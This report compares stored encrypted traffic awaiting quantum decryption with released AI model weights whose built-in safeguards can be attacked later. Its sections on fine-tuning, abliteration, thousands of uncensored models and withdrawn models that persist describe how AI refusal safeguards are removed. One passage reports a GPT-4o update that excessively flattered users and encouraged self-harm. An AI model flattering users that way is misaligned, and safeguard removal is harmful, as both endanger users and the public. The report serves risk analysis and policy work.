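# Archived AI model weights and the "store now, decrypt later" threat

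## What do stored ciphertext and released model weights have in common?

"Store now, decrypt later", also called "harvest now, decrypt later", is an attack in which an adversary records encrypted data today and decrypts it once a machine exists that can break the encryption. That machine is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption in common use. Nobody has built one yet, but governments are already replacing that encryption, partly because data recorded this year will still exist when one is built.

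Openly released AI models raise a similar problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, cannot get them back. Anyone who keeps a copy can attack its built-in protections years later, with methods and computing power that did not exist at release.

### Capture, storage, decryption

Public-key encryption uses two linked keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can turn the result, called ciphertext, back into readable text. The scheme relies on a mathematical operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no ordinary computer can recover them from a large enough product in any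 useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and uses shorter keys. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) explains that Shor's algorithm, a procedure for quantum computers, can break both systems because the time it takes to solve either problem grows only modestly with the length of the key.

Most internet traffic uses public-key methods only at the start, when two computers agree on a shared session key. They then encrypt everything else with a faster symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Quantum computers threaten symmetric ciphers much less, and doubling the key length restores the lost security margin. The attacker therefore targets the opening exchange, because breaking it reveals the session key, which decrypts the whole conversation.

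*On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack into three phases. In the interception phase, the adversary taps a fibre-optic cable or collects data at a server, which triggers no alert and leaves no forensic trace. In the storage phase, it keeps the recordings, for decades if necessary. In the decryption phase, it uses a quantum computer to read them. Only this last phase requires the ability to break encryption, so the threat can be real today even though the necessary quantum computer does not yet exist.

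To check that a recording is enough, the same team ran the sequence against four protocols that protect web traffic and remote logins. They had no quantum computer, so they altered the software to log the private keys that such a machine would recover, then tried to rebuild everything else from the recorded packets. They succeeded every time, but the amount of traffic that a single recovered key could decrypt varied. In an older mode of TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, one server key decrypts every session that relied on it. Newer modes have forward secrecy, which means that each session uses a fresh temporary key and the attacker has to break the sessions one by one. That takes more work, but the recorded sessions can still be decrypted.

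### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the question of urgency to one line:

x + y > z

Data must stay secret for x years, migrating to new encryption takes y years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in z years. If x + y is larger than z, an adversary will be able to read some of the data while it must still be secret.

Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 25 years (x), needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption (y), and faces a quantum computer that can break its current encryption in 12 years (z). Then x + y is 33, which exceeds z by 21. A record sent today must stay secret until year 25, and one sent in year 8, just before the migration finishes, must stay secret until year 33, but both are readable from year 12. Anything the hospital sent in the past 13 years will also still be sensitive in year 12. An adversary who has recorded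 all this traffic can therefore read 21 years' worth of it too early, made up of the 13 years already sent and the 8 years still to be sent before the migration is complete. Migrating faster reduces only the 8 years of future traffic, so even switching today would leave the past 13 years exposed.

The least certain term in the calculation is z, the time until the machine exists. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite surveys in which experts expect it between 2030 and 2040, and put the odds of breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key within 15 years at roughly even. Better algorithms and error correction could bring the date forward, as could better hardware. Mothukuri and Parizi describe work that used such algorithms and error correction, without a larger machine, to cut the estimated number of physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break such a key from about 20 million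 to under 1 million. That is still far more than the 105 qubits in Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024.

### Weights and the safeguards inside them

In practice, a language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, plus code to run it. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for people working in biosecurity, distinguishes closed-weight models, which users prompt through the developer's servers without access to the weights, from open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download.

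Here, a safeguard is a property of the weights meant to keep a dangerous capability out of users' reach. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing what it knows. Unlearning is training applied to a finished model to remove or suppress particular knowledge. In data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Many hosted services also run separate filters that screen prompts and answers, but these sit outside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who runs the model on a private machine can switch these filters off.

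Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It is mostly harmless and is the usual way to adapt a general model to a task such as legal drafting. It is also a convenient way to tamper with a model, which means changing its weights or internal activity to undo a safeguard. Tamper resistance is how much tampering a safeguard withstands, and researchers usually measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. The circumvention cost is the resources an attacker needs to recover the withheld capability. Elicitation is getting more capability out of existing weights through better prompting, tools or further training. It can make an old model more dangerous even when there is no safeguard to undo.

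Some of these protections are easy to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed a sturdier method because a few steps of fine-tuning had already defeated both refusal training and unlearning. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, says that removing safety features from downloaded weights takes far fewer resources and less technical knowledge than training a new model, and that outsiders may never learn of it unless the person uploads the result. An attacker has no need to wait when a safeguard is this weak, so the analogy with stored ciphertext applies only to safeguards that hold at the time of release.

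### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can stop distributing such a model, which makes it harder to find, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

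Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a developer who releases a model's weights gives up the ability to update the filters, cut off a user, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the service down. Zhang also cites a division of protective measures into four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and the resilience of society at large. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer can't change how that copy was trained or control its deployment and monitoring, so society's resilience is the only layer that can still improve.

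Developers can approach this point gradually through staged release, which opens access in steps, for example to vetted testers, then through a hosted service, then as weights. How much caution a release deserves depends partly on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools.

Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked, and theft would be closer to a wiretap than open release is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. With open release, an adversary can obtain the model the same way as everyone else, without stealing it.

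### The two cases side by side

| | Recorded ciphertext | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary captures | Encrypted traffic, including the opening exchange that set the session key | A complete, working model |
| What protects it | A mathematical problem too hard for ordinary computers | Training that suppresses a dangerous capability or never supplies it |
| What the adversary waits for | A cryptographically relevant quantum computer | Better methods of tampering or elicitation, or cheaper computing power |
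| What the defender can still change afterwards | The encryption of future traffic, and any recorded secret that can be replaced, such as a password | The next model, and defences in the outside world |

The bottom row is the most important part of the comparison. Migrating to new encryption protects only what an organisation sends afterwards, not traffic that someone has already archived. Similarly, a developer that discovers a better safeguard can build it into its next model, but downloaded copies of earlier models keep the old one. In both cases the defender sets the strength of the protection once, while the attacker can try at any later time and needs to succeed only once.

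For a single released model, Mosca's inequality reduces to x > z, where x is how long the capability stays dangerous and z is how long the safeguard holds. The migration time, y, drops out because the developer cannot upgrade the safeguard on copies that people have already downloaded. Migration time matters again when a developer keeps releasing new models with a safeguard it already knows is weak, because each release adds to the stock of exposed copies.

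The other rows match less closely. Ciphertext is useless to a thief until it can be read, whereas a released model is useful from the first day, and its safeguard covers only a small part of what it can do. Ciphertext certainly has a message behind it, but a model may hold little for a later attacker to recover if its developer filtered the training data. Under forward secrecy, breaking one session doesn't help the attacker break the next, while a single person who strips a model's safeguard can upload the altered model for everyone. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

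Blockchains are closer to the open release of model weights than data intercepted from a cable is, because anyone can copy their records without intercepting anything. Mothukuri and Parizi cite a September 2025 Federal Reserve analysis of blockchains, which create permanent public records of encrypted transactions. Those records stay vulnerable even after the system adopts stronger algorithms.

Under one proposal, a developer could publish a model in encrypted form, which would make the likeness to stored ciphertext almost literal. The developer would keep the ability to encrypt the inputs, so nobody could run the model without the developer's cooperation. This would use homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. Casper and colleagues discuss the idea as a possible intermediate stage before full release. Current systems can handle only models with tens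 of millions of parameters, however, and gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Campbell (2026) applies the phrase "harvest now, decrypt later" to openly released weights, but the secret he considers is a cryptographic key stored in the weights. His preprint, *Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration*, has not been peer reviewed. He built a 30-layer neural network that carries out AES-128, a standard symmetric cipher, with the key stored among the network's parameters. Its output matched an independent implementation on all 10,000 random tests. Two open-source scanners that look for malicious code in model files did not flag it, though they correctly flagged a file known to be malicious.

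Campbell worries that a supplier could smuggle a long-lived key out of a secure organisation in a public model, and that anyone who ever learns where to look could read it. He writes that "the exposure is realized at the moment of distribution", as it is with recorded traffic. The parallel is right in that neither exposure can be undone. But in his scenario somebody plants the key on purpose, and extracting it takes only a recipe, so the adversary is not waiting for technology to improve. He does not claim that any model in circulation contains such a key, and his argument does not involve safeguards against misuse.

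No published work appears to use either phrase for the safeguards on released weights. The comparison has to draw on two literatures, one on migration to new encryption and one on the risks of open models, whose authors rarely cite each other. On the AI side, the UK AI Security Institute warns that open weights can let harmful capabilities spread "rapidly and irreversibly". Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work onerous enough. Zhang includes an attacker's time horizon, along with money and technical skill, among the six attributes that developers should specify before they test a model for release.

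Two other arguments come even closer to this comparison, though they don't use the cryptographic term. Some writers on biosecurity treat tamper resistance as a way to gain time for other defences, because computing costs will eventually fall far enough for attackers to afford to break any given safeguard. Others have observed that latent capabilities in open weights can emerge long after publication, when someone applies a training technique that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

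## Do adversaries really store ciphertext, and what has policy done about it?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone recording traffic to decrypt it later with a quantum computer. The evidence for it is indirect. The United States once collected encrypted cables for years before it could read any of them, and its rules let intelligence agencies keep encrypted messages longer than readable ones. Governments have decided that this is reason enough to replace encryption that a quantum computer could break.

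### Venona

During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States reported to Moscow by encrypted telegram. OSTI's *The VENONA Intercepts*, a US Department of Energy history, describes these messages as easy to collect, because the US government obtained copies of the cables that Soviet embassies and consulates sent and received. Cable companies had been gathering them for the US Army since 1939, according to The Black Vault's *VENONA An Overview*, a copy of an official history. The Army did not seriously try to read them until February 1943, because it believed nobody could break the system.

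That belief was reasonable, because the Soviets used one-time pads. A one-time pad encrypts each message with a random key that is as long as the message and is thrown away after one use. No amount of computing power can break this encryption if its users follow the rules. The Soviets didn't always follow them, and Army codebreakers gradually found a procedural error that exposed many of the messages. The codebreakers read the first fragments in 1946 and were recovering numerous messages by 1948.

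By then the messages were at least three years old, but they referred to spies whom nobody had caught. Between 1948 and 1951 they led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, all connected with atomic espionage. Moscow learned of the programme in 1949 through Kim Philby, its agent in British intelligence, but OSTI notes that Moscow could do nothing to stop it; the Americans already had the cables. They went on decrypting wartime messages through the 1950s and beyond, with diminishing results, and closed the programme in 1980. NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, eventually published all roughly 3,000 translations.

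Venona is good evidence that a state will collect messages it cannot yet read, and that reading old messages can still do serious damage. It is weaker evidence about the quantum threat. The codebreakers succeeded because of a Soviet mistake that affected only messages sent up to 1945, whereas a quantum computer would break public-key encryption even when it had been used correctly. The Army also knew whose cables it wanted and got them from a few companies, while somebody recording internet traffic has to find the valuable part of a far larger flow.

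### What US agencies may keep

American law sets a five-year limit on keeping many of the communications that intelligence agencies pick up incidentally, but exempts encrypted ones. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, enacted in December 2014, applies to collection without a court order that is likely to sweep in Americans' private calls and messages. An agency may keep such a message beyond five years if it is "enciphered or reasonably believed to have a secret meaning". This exception applies to messages whose content nobody has seen, while several of the others depend on the content, such as whether the message is evidence of a crime.

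Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed agencies to target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Under the NSA's rules for this large programme, *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024), the agency could normally keep foreign communications involving Americans for five years after the authorisation behind the collection expired. But it could keep anything that appeared to be encrypted for as long as the material was "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis". A new five-year period began on the day of decryption, so the NSA could keep a message from 2024 that it first decrypted in 2040 until 2045.

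Techdirt's *NSA* (2013) quotes an almost identical clause from an earlier version that leaked in June 2013. In September 2025, ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, released procedures that supersede the 2024 text (ODNI, 2025).

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), surveillance can continue under existing court authorisations until they expire, and lawmakers say the court issued the latest one, for a year, in March 2026. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported in November that supporters hoped to revive the programme through the annual defence bill. The lapse did not remove the 2014 provision, which belongs to a different law.

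These rules show that at least one government has planned for ciphertext it cannot yet read. But they only permit the NSA to keep encrypted traffic, and don't show how much it holds or whether it expects a quantum computer to decrypt it. They are also US rules, so they don't show whether the adversaries in the American warnings store ciphertext.

### What the warnings claim

In August 2023 the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the standards institute NIST published joint advice on preparing for quantum computers. In the announcement, NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), the agencies warned that cyber actors "could target our nation's most sensitive information now". The guidance, as quoted by SecurityWeek, says attackers "could be targeting data today that would still require protection in the future". Both sentences describe a possibility, and neither identifies a culprit.

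Mothukuri and Parizi attribute the cautious phrasing to the secrecy of intelligence work. They may be right, but agencies with no direct evidence would choose the same words. The two researchers also describe incidents in which internet traffic took a suspicious route. In June 2019, a Swiss data centre operator's routing error sent traffic for several large European mobile networks through China Telecom for more than two hours. In April 2020, the Russian operator Rostelecom announced routes for more than 8,000 blocks of addresses, including some belonging to Google, Amazon and Facebook, and drew their traffic through Russia for about an hour. Mothukuri and Parizi acknowledge that such events can be configuration errors, and neither case shows that anyone recorded the traffic.

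Large-scale interception by states is better documented. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite official US reviews of the government's own surveillance programmes as evidence. It is still an assumption that some state selects the traffic a quantum computer could decrypt and stores it for later decryption.

### What an archive would cost

Blanco-Romero and colleagues asked whether an adversary could afford the storage for such an archive. They used the simulated attacks on four protocols described earlier to measure how many bytes an attacker has to store. Ciphertext looks random, so it can't be compressed. The attacker also needs an exact copy of the opening exchange, because the session keys depend on every byte of it. This overhead can make the recording several times larger than the content in sessions carrying less than a kilobyte, but it adds only a few percent in sessions above 100 kilobytes.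 Recording the whole internet would therefore take roughly as much storage as the volume of traffic.

The team took world traffic in 2025 to be 8.8 zettabytes (8.8 billion terabytes) and the price of cloud archive storage to be $12.16 per terabyte a year. Keeping 1% of a year's traffic would then cost about $1.1 billion a year, and keeping all of it $107 billion. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different session sizes and with storage prices up to 30% higher or lower, and the 1% archive still cost on the order of a billion dollars. A state with its own tape library could spend less, because tape costs a one-time $5.25 or so per terabyte and lasts more than 50 years in storage. The tape for 1% of a year's traffic would cost about $460 million.

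The annual figure pays for one year's traffic, however, and an attacker who is waiting for a machine has to add another year's traffic every year. For that the study uses a running total:

total cost = Σ (T − i) × V × C × (1 + g)^i × (1 − d)^i, for i = 0 to T − 1

T is the number of years until decryption, V is the volume recorded in the first year and C is the starting price of storage. Traffic grows at rate g and the price of storage falls at rate d. The formula includes T − i because the attacker must store the first year's recordings for the full period but the last year's for only one year.

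Suppose the wait is ten years, and traffic and prices stay constant. The attacker pays for the first year's recordings ten times, the second year's nine times, and so on, for a total of 55 annual payments. Storing 1% of world traffic would then cost about $59 billion. If traffic grows by 25% and storage gets 5% cheaper each year, both near the middle of the study's ranges, the total is about $108 billion.

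Blanco-Romero and colleagues conclude that the largest states can afford even full capture. That is hard to accept over a decade, since the same calculation for all traffic gives $5.9 trillion before any growth. Their case for a selective archive is much more convincing. An adversary interested in hospitals or foreign ministries needs far less than 1% of the world's traffic, if it can pick out the right connections. Today it often can, because most connections reveal the website's name before encryption begins. A newer extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides that name. Where many sites share the same addresses, the attacker must then guess from packet sizes and timing or record much more traffic.

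The calculation leaves out the cost of interception. Tapping a backbone cable, placing equipment in a data centre or securing a network operator's help can all be expensive, and the cost varies too much between countries for the team to estimate. Some states pass part of it on to others, as Russia does through its Yarovaya laws, which require internet providers to collect the data. Collecting openly released weights involves no interception cost.

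### Why decryption is the bottleneck

Most modern connections have forward secrecy, so an attacker must recover a separate key for each session. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite estimates that a quantum computer would need hours or days to recover one 256-bit elliptic-curve key. At an optimistic one hour per key, one machine running continuously would decrypt 8,760 sessions a year. The internet carries roughly 10 trillion sessions a day. An attacker with a full archive would have to choose its targets, and almost all of the archive would stay unread until quantum computers became fast and plentiful.

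Defenders can add to an attacker's work at this stage with little extra effort. In SSH, the protocol for remote logins, the two computers can agree on a new key partway through a session. When researchers set a low limit on how much data one key could protect, a 5-megabyte transfer used 37 separate keys. Storage needs rose by only 2.1%, but if each key takes an hour to break, the attacker needs 37 hours instead of one. Padding messages with empty data is a much worse defence, because the defender has to transmit every extra byte that the attacker stores.

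Changing keys has limits too. It doesn't protect a password sent in the first few kilobytes, before the first change. TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, can update its keys during a session. But it calculates each new key from the previous one, so an attacker who recovers the first key can calculate the rest. Engineers are drafting an extension that would fix this.

The study doesn't estimate the dollar cost of quantum computing, so its finding that decryption costs more than storage compares a storage bill in dollars with a workload on a machine that nobody has built. The finding still seems sound for the first such machines, which will be scarce, but it is less certain for an attacker who can wait another 20 years.

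### How large a machine, and when

An estimate of the machine's size has to specify whether it counts physical or logical qubits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer combines hundreds of them into one logical qubit that is reliable enough for a long calculation. Craig Gidney estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard RSA key would take under a million physical qubits. Mothukuri and Parizi note that this figure assumes one error per thousand operations and would change under different assumptions.

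Google's Willow chip is about 10,000 times too small. It matters because errors fell as Google added qubits, when many researchers had feared that errors would accumulate in larger machines. Other designs have more qubits, including an array of 6,100 neutral atoms, but qubit count alone does not make a working computer. Several manufacturers plan to have at least 100,000 physical qubits by the early 2030s, which Mothukuri and Parizi estimate would supply between 100 and 400 logical qubits. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2,330 logical qubits, so even the planned machines would need to be at least about six times as large.

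Expert opinion has nevertheless moved towards earlier dates. Mothukuri and Parizi report a 2024 survey in which 47 specialists put the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer by 2034 at 34%, twice the 17% given for that date in the equivalent 2022 survey. They also note that the field has repeatedly missed its own forecasts over the past two decades. Bouke (2026), in *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, reports that current estimates range from about a decade to considerably longer.

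### Standards and deadlines

In August 2024 NIST completed its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. The standard that matters for recorded traffic is ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a session key. The other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and forging a signature years later would not decrypt an earlier conversation.

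ML-KEM and the main signature standard both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bouke points out that one mathematical advance could weaken both. Several national agencies therefore require a hybrid that combines the new method with an older one, so that an attacker has to break both methods.

Under the NSA's timetable, US national security systems were to support post-quantum cryptography by 2025 and must use it exclusively by 2035, according to Blanco-Romero and colleagues. US government bodies must also compile annual inventories of the encryption they use. Bouke finds that many other countries have adopted a similar timeline. The United Kingdom has published a national timeline. The European Union is preparing legislation and presents the change partly as a matter of technological independence, while Germany and France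 have their own requirements for hybrid schemes. China is developing its own algorithms. Most countries outside this leading group have general cybersecurity strategies that don't cover quantum computers.

Large technology companies have moved faster than many governments. By late 2025, more than half of the traffic from human users on Cloudflare, a network that carries data for many websites, used post-quantum key agreement. Google has built it into the Chrome browser, and Microsoft aims to convert all its products and services by 2033. The Cloudflare figure covers only one well-maintained network, and older industrial equipment that needs new firmware will take much longer. Two computers choose their key-agreement method in the open, so an eavesdropper can also see which sessions have the new protection, discard them and store only the rest.

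### How storage moves the deadline

Bouke sets the deadline for new encryption by taking the date when a quantum computer that can break current encryption arrives, then subtracting the number of years the data must stay secret. The subtraction allows for adversaries recording traffic to decrypt later. If nobody recorded traffic, the deadline would be the arrival date itself. This calculation is Mosca's inequality rearranged to give defenders a deadline.

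The table applies this rule to three kinds of data. It uses the secrecy periods given by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, and the earliest and latest years in which they expect the machine to arrive, 2030 and 2040.

| Data | Years it must stay secret | Last safe year to send it if the machine arrives in 2030 | Last safe year if it arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audits | 7 | 2023 | 2033 |
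| Classified communications | 25 | 2005 | 2015 |
| Health records, upper estimate | 50 | 1980 | 1990 |

The deadline has already passed for classified communications and health records, so a government that meets a 2035 target can only limit how much more of this data it exposes. Only the deadline for financial audits may still be ahead, depending on when a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives.

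### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic can accept all the mathematics and still think the threat exaggerated. The quantum computer needed to break the encryption is several orders of magnitude beyond current hardware, and the plans for closing the gap come largely from companies that sell quantum computers. Willow's best-known feat, a calculation that would supposedly take an ordinary computer 10^25 years, has no use in codebreaking. The surveyed experts work in the field and have been too optimistic before. Spies can also use easier methods, such as breaking into a computer to read messages before encryption or after decryption, and they can learn a lot just from who contacts whom. A state with those methods has less reason to pay for a huge archive that it may never decrypt.

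Part of the reply is that passive recording leaves no trace, while a break-in can be discovered. Records of who contacted whom also can't replace the messages. Venona is evidence that states collect messages they don't expect to read, since the Army began collecting when it considered the system unbreakable. Even a small chance that quantum computers will make messages readable is enough reason to archive a modest number from valuable targets.

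The disagreement about dates matters less than it seems for the longest-lived secrets. Suppose the sceptic is right and a quantum computer that can break current encryption does not arrive until 2060. Data that must stay secret for 25 years would still need new encryption by 2035, when the NSA's timetable ends. Health records that must stay secret for 50 years would have needed it in 2010. A financial audit that must stay secret for seven years would not need it until 2053, so its owner could reasonably wait for the new algorithms to mature.

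## Who keeps copies of released weights, and for what?

Hosting sites, companies, researchers and hobbyists all keep copies of open-weight models, mostly for ordinary reasons. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone keeps weights to attack their safeguards later. An attacker may not need to keep a copy, because other people's copies are free to download. Storing a private copy of even a very large model costs about $9 a year.

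### How copies spread

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website that stores models for anyone to download. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site held 2,142,823 public repositories in October 2025. Each repository is a folder for one model or one version of a model, and many contain something a user made from somebody else's weights. The paper traces more than a million links between these repositories and the ones they were made from.

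The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open models, on 28 August 2026. The model's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads on 6 September, along with 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Two days later the download count had reached 442,064. The much smaller gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues checked.

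Download counts are a poor guide to the number of copies. If every download of GLM-5.3 had been complete, users would have moved about 330,000 terabytes in eleven days, though few of them have the hardware to run the model. Many of those downloads were probably partial or automatic. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the figures, particularly for small models. The figures can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and install it on all its servers, and some users download from other sites, such as ModelScope. People can share weights on a hard drive or by torrent, which lets downloaders send pieces of a file to one another without a central host.

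Other users then compress the files. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely, which makes the model smaller but somewhat worse. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) lists versions of that model from 1,508 gigabytes down to 217, and warns that the smallest loses a good deal of quality. A 467-gigabyte version would just fit in the memory of a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. Compression therefore lets many more people run a large model. It also permanently discards information, so someone hoping to recover a hidden capability years later would be better off with the original.

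### Copies with the safeguards removed

Many people alter a model so that it never refuses requests. A popular technique called abliteration changes the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR.

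Other counts use wider definitions. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found about 7,000 models by searching the site for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, reported the largest total, which also includes compressed copies, user-made blends of other models, and training datasets.

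| Source | Published | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | October 2025 | Repositories of models with altered safety behaviour | 8,608 |
| Casper | November 2025 | Search results for "uncensored" or "abliterated" | About 7,000 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | Over 6,000 |
| 10a Labs | September 2026 | 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends and 178 datasets | 12,360 |

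All these totals are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model, GPT-5, to sort the repositories and did not measure its error rate. The label also does not guarantee that a model's safeguards are gone. 10a Labs reports that the models in Sokhansanj's study complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so they still refused about a quarter.

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that produced models with safeguards removed and at least 1,011 that compressed and re-uploaded them. Only 24% of the producers did both. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the busiest of these takes public requests in a forum with roughly 3,000 discussions. These accounts compress models to make them easy to run, but the additional copies also make the models hard to remove.

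Each original model had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varied widely by producer. One producer's 192 models had roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged about two. People also favour small models. Those with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card, made up 41% of the entries. The evidence of heavy copying is therefore strongest for models much less capable than GLM-5.3.

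Producers made about 89 new originals a month before an automated tool for removing safeguards appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the following four and a half months. Most of these models have no safeguards left for a later attacker to break, but they are still relevant to the comparison with stored ciphertext because they show how readily strangers copy weights and keep them online.

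### What happened to withdrawn models

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. The team said on 16 April that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before a release, Android Authority reported. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 404 Media. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had also put WizardLM-2 on its service, and kept offering it under a more generic name after the withdrawal.

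Microsoft had said only that nobody had run the test on WizardLM-2, not that the model was dangerous. People might hesitate to repost a model that its developer had withdrawn because it could help people build weapons, but a few willing people would be enough to keep it available.

Copies can also outlast the account that published them. Triangle104, the second most active of the accounts that compressed altered models, had published 936 of them. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting its data. 10a Labs says copies of those files persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. It concludes that removing an original does little to reduce supply, and that acting against the few accounts that produce most of the compressed copies would do more.

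The best figures on copies of banned models are for image models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) examined eight hosting sites and identified 23,947 models that their makers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual images. About 41% had copies on more than one site. About 12% were still available after the site that first hosted them had banned them. Many of these were listed on CivArchive, which publishes no content rules and links to files stored on other sites. When the hosting site Civitai tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, many models moved to CivArchive the next day.

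The 12% is a share of all the models that Wang and colleagues found, which would not include a model whose every copy had disappeared, so the study can't show that bans never work. WizardLM-2 is well known partly because it survived. These cases show that a withdrawal can fail within hours or days, but not how often withdrawals succeed. An obscure model that nobody copied may well be gone.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for stripping safeguards from models, is working to keep the tool available even if sites such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models, according to NPR. He objects to a small number of companies deciding what a model may answer.

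### Use restrictions disappear from the copies

A licence is one of the few controls a developer can attach to weights it no longer holds. Some licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. The weights themselves don't contain these terms, so anyone who makes a new version has to restate them on that version's page.

Xu and colleagues measured how often licence restrictions carry over when people alter a model. They started with 1,916 models whose licences restrict harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of alteration, such as fine-tuning, compression, or blending with another model. The share of descendants that still showed evidence of a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 12% would show any after four steps.

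The team also asked whether the public records of a model and its ancestors were complete enough to determine which terms applied. Seven steps from the original, they were complete enough for only 9% of descendants. The licences of Python packages also become less strict over the first two steps, but then level off because each package lists its dependencies in machine-readable form.

Requiring every model to declare a licence could help. Xu and colleagues simulated such a rule, with a restrictive licence as the default when no ancestor had declared one. If the rule reached three-quarters of the models with missing information, records would remain usable for about 20 steps on average.

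The study covers only one site at one date, and it concerns public evidence of restrictions, not their legal force. A restriction may still bind someone who has never seen it, though it may be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it. An attacker can ignore even a visible licence, so the vanishing restrictions make little difference to deliberate misuse but matter more to honest users. Poor records would also hamper anyone who found a weak safeguard and wanted to trace the models that had inherited it.

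### What a copy costs to keep

GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, according to ilSoftware.it, and Z.ai distributes it in a format that uses about one byte for each. The file is therefore about 744 gigabytes, or 0.744 terabytes. At $12.16 per terabyte a year, the cloud archive price that Blanco-Romero and colleagues used for intercepted traffic, the cost is:

0.744 × $12.16 ≈ $9.05 a year

Cornelißen puts the number of parameters slightly higher, at 753 billion, which adds about 11 cents a year. The 1,508-gigabyte version would cost about $18 a year and the 217-gigabyte version less than $3.

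Storing 1% of one year's internet traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year. The same amount of storage would hold about 118 million copies of GLM-5.3.

The cost difference is just as large for a growing collection. If someone saves a dozen models of this size every year for ten years and prices stay constant, storage takes 660 annual payments of $9.05, or about $6,000 in total. Calculated the same way, a ten-year archive of 1% of internet traffic costs about $59 billion. A state could afford that selective traffic archive, while the archive of weights is within reach of almost anyone.

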